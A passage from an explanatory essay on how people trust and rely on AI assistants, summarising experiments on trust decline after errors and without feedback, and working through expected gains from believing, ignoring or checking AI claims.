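Research on automation distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do. The two can differ, and in experiments by Jones and colleagues, people sometimes noticed that an assistant was unreliable and followed it anyway. In Experiment 1, participants were asked how likely they would be to follow the always-wrong assistant's advice in a real situation. They rated it 2.5 out of 7, but 61 per cent had just followed it on the final question. In Experiment 2, which gave no feedback, participants correctly judged that the always-right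 assistant had made fewer errors than the others, yet all three were about equally persuasive.

Surveys that ask developers or the public whether they trust the accuracy of AI measure attitudes. If stated trust fell from one year to the next, people might have started checking answers more, or they might have kept using them as before. To measure discounting, researchers need to know how often people act on AI claims when the claims are right and when they are wrong.

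Even stated trust can be slow to fall without feedback. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave 205 people 40 questions each, with an AI's answer and an explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong, and a language model had written persuasive explanations for them. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and weren't told which answers were right. Average trust fell from 4.9 near the start to 4.5 near the end. The statistical model gives a smaller decline of about 0.2 points over the whole session.

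Participants responded only weakly to a system that was wrong three times in four. Whether the previous explanation was misleading had almost no effect on their trust in the next one. Participants who said they had relied on the explanation trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, with average ratings of 4.53 and 4.59. Those who relied on their own knowledge rated their trust in wrong answers at 4.47 and in right ones at 5.76. On hard questions, participants trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones.

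Fan and colleagues also found that trust dropped to about 2 after ten "detected" attacks in a row. But they counted an attack as detected when the participant rated the answer 3 or less, so long streaks would be more common among people who distrusted everything. This makes the result weaker evidence of learning than the decline over the session.

### After a run of confident errors

When people do get feedback, they can keep discounting an AI's confident claims after its errors have stopped. In an early experiment, reported in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants saw a simulated AI's answers to 60 invented questions and its confidence in them. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned whether the answer was right.

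For one group, the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy throughout. Another group saw ten such answers, then five wrong answers given with 70 to 100 per cent confidence, then 45 more like the first ten. The second group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the first, and its bets stayed lower until the end of the session. By the last 20 questions, the second group judged the AI's answers almost as well as the first, at 90 per cent against 92, but still bet less, 5.3 cents against 6.8.

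A single confident error had no clear effect on bets. Three errors lowered bets by about 0.8 cents and five by 1.4, but seven and nine lowered them no more than five did. People who saw five errors won 158 cents over the rest of the game, compared with 207 for those who saw none.

After five correct answers given with low confidence, participants won 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 after the confident errors and 5.2 with no disruption. In a further test, the errors affected only trivia or only maths questions. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected topic and by 0.53 cents on the other, so distrust spread to claims whose reliability had not changed. This resembles a receiver who discounts every signal from a sender after being misled on one subject.

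These participants gave up money by betting low, but they could not know that the errors were over. Someone who has seen five confident errors in the last 15 answers has reason to be careful for a while. Dhuliawala and colleagues also acknowledge that distrust might fade between sessions, which they could not observe in a single session of about seven minutes.

### Believing false claims and ignoring true ones

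Which error is worse depends on the stakes and on how accurate the assistant is. Suppose the user from the earlier example, who gains 1 from a right claim and loses 4 from a wrong one, hears only claims that sound certain.

| Share of claims that are right | Gain per claim if she acts on all | Gain per claim if she ignores all | Costlier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −1.00 | 0 | Believing |
| 75% | −0.25 | 0 | Believing |
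| 82% | 0.10 | 0 | Ignoring |
| 95% | 0.75 | 0 | Ignoring |

As an assistant becomes more accurate, she loses more by habitually distrusting it and less by habitually believing it. Past experience with a weaker model can therefore mislead her, just as errors in Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment misled participants after the errors had stopped. But if she starts using the better assistant for decisions where a mistake costs 20 instead of 4, she again loses money by acting on claims that are 95 per cent reliable, an average of 0.05 per claim (0.95 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05).

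The experiments suggest that people who get no feedback err mainly by believing false claims, and that prompt feedback reduces this error. But people who get feedback may ignore useful signals when a system is less accurate the more confident it sounds, or after it has recovered from a run of errors.

Checking can reduce both errors, as it did for the curl team with AI-written bug reports, but it takes effort. Suppose a check always reveals the truth and uses effort equivalent to a loss of 0.5 for the user in the opening example. If every claim sounds certain, she does best to check them all, for an average gain of 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 per claim. If the labels are accurate, she can act on the 90 per cent claims unchecked, gaining an average of 0.5 each, and check only the 60 per cent claims, gaining an average of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 each. Her overall average gain rises to 0.30 per claim, and she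 makes half as many checks.
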